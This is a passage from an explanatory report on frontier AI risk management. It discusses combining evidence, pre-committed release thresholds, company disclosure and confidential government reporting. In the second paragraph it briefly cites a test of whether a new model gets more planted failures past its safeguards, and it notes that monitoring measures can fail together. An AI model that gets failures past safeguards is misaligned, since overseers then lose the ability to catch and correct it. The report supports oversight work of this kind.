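No accepted method exists for combining all this evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists combining test results, usage data and incident reports in a single risk model as an unsolved problem. Counting how many measures improve would be a poor substitute, because several depend on the same monitoring and could all be wrong together.

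Developers could still decide in advance how they would respond to a bad result. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does and how often people intervene, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits. A developer could promise, for example, to delay a release if the new model got more planted failures past its safeguards than the previous model. Mowshowitz expects companies to change such a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. An outside body would therefore be a better judge of whether a model had crossed it.

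More disclosure is likely. In September Anthropic said it was setting up a process for regularly publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what to report and when. Some figures may be too sensitive to publish because they could reveal weaknesses to attackers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect these in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. But industry totals, like California's planned yearly summaries, would not distinguish between models, so governments would also need figures for each model.
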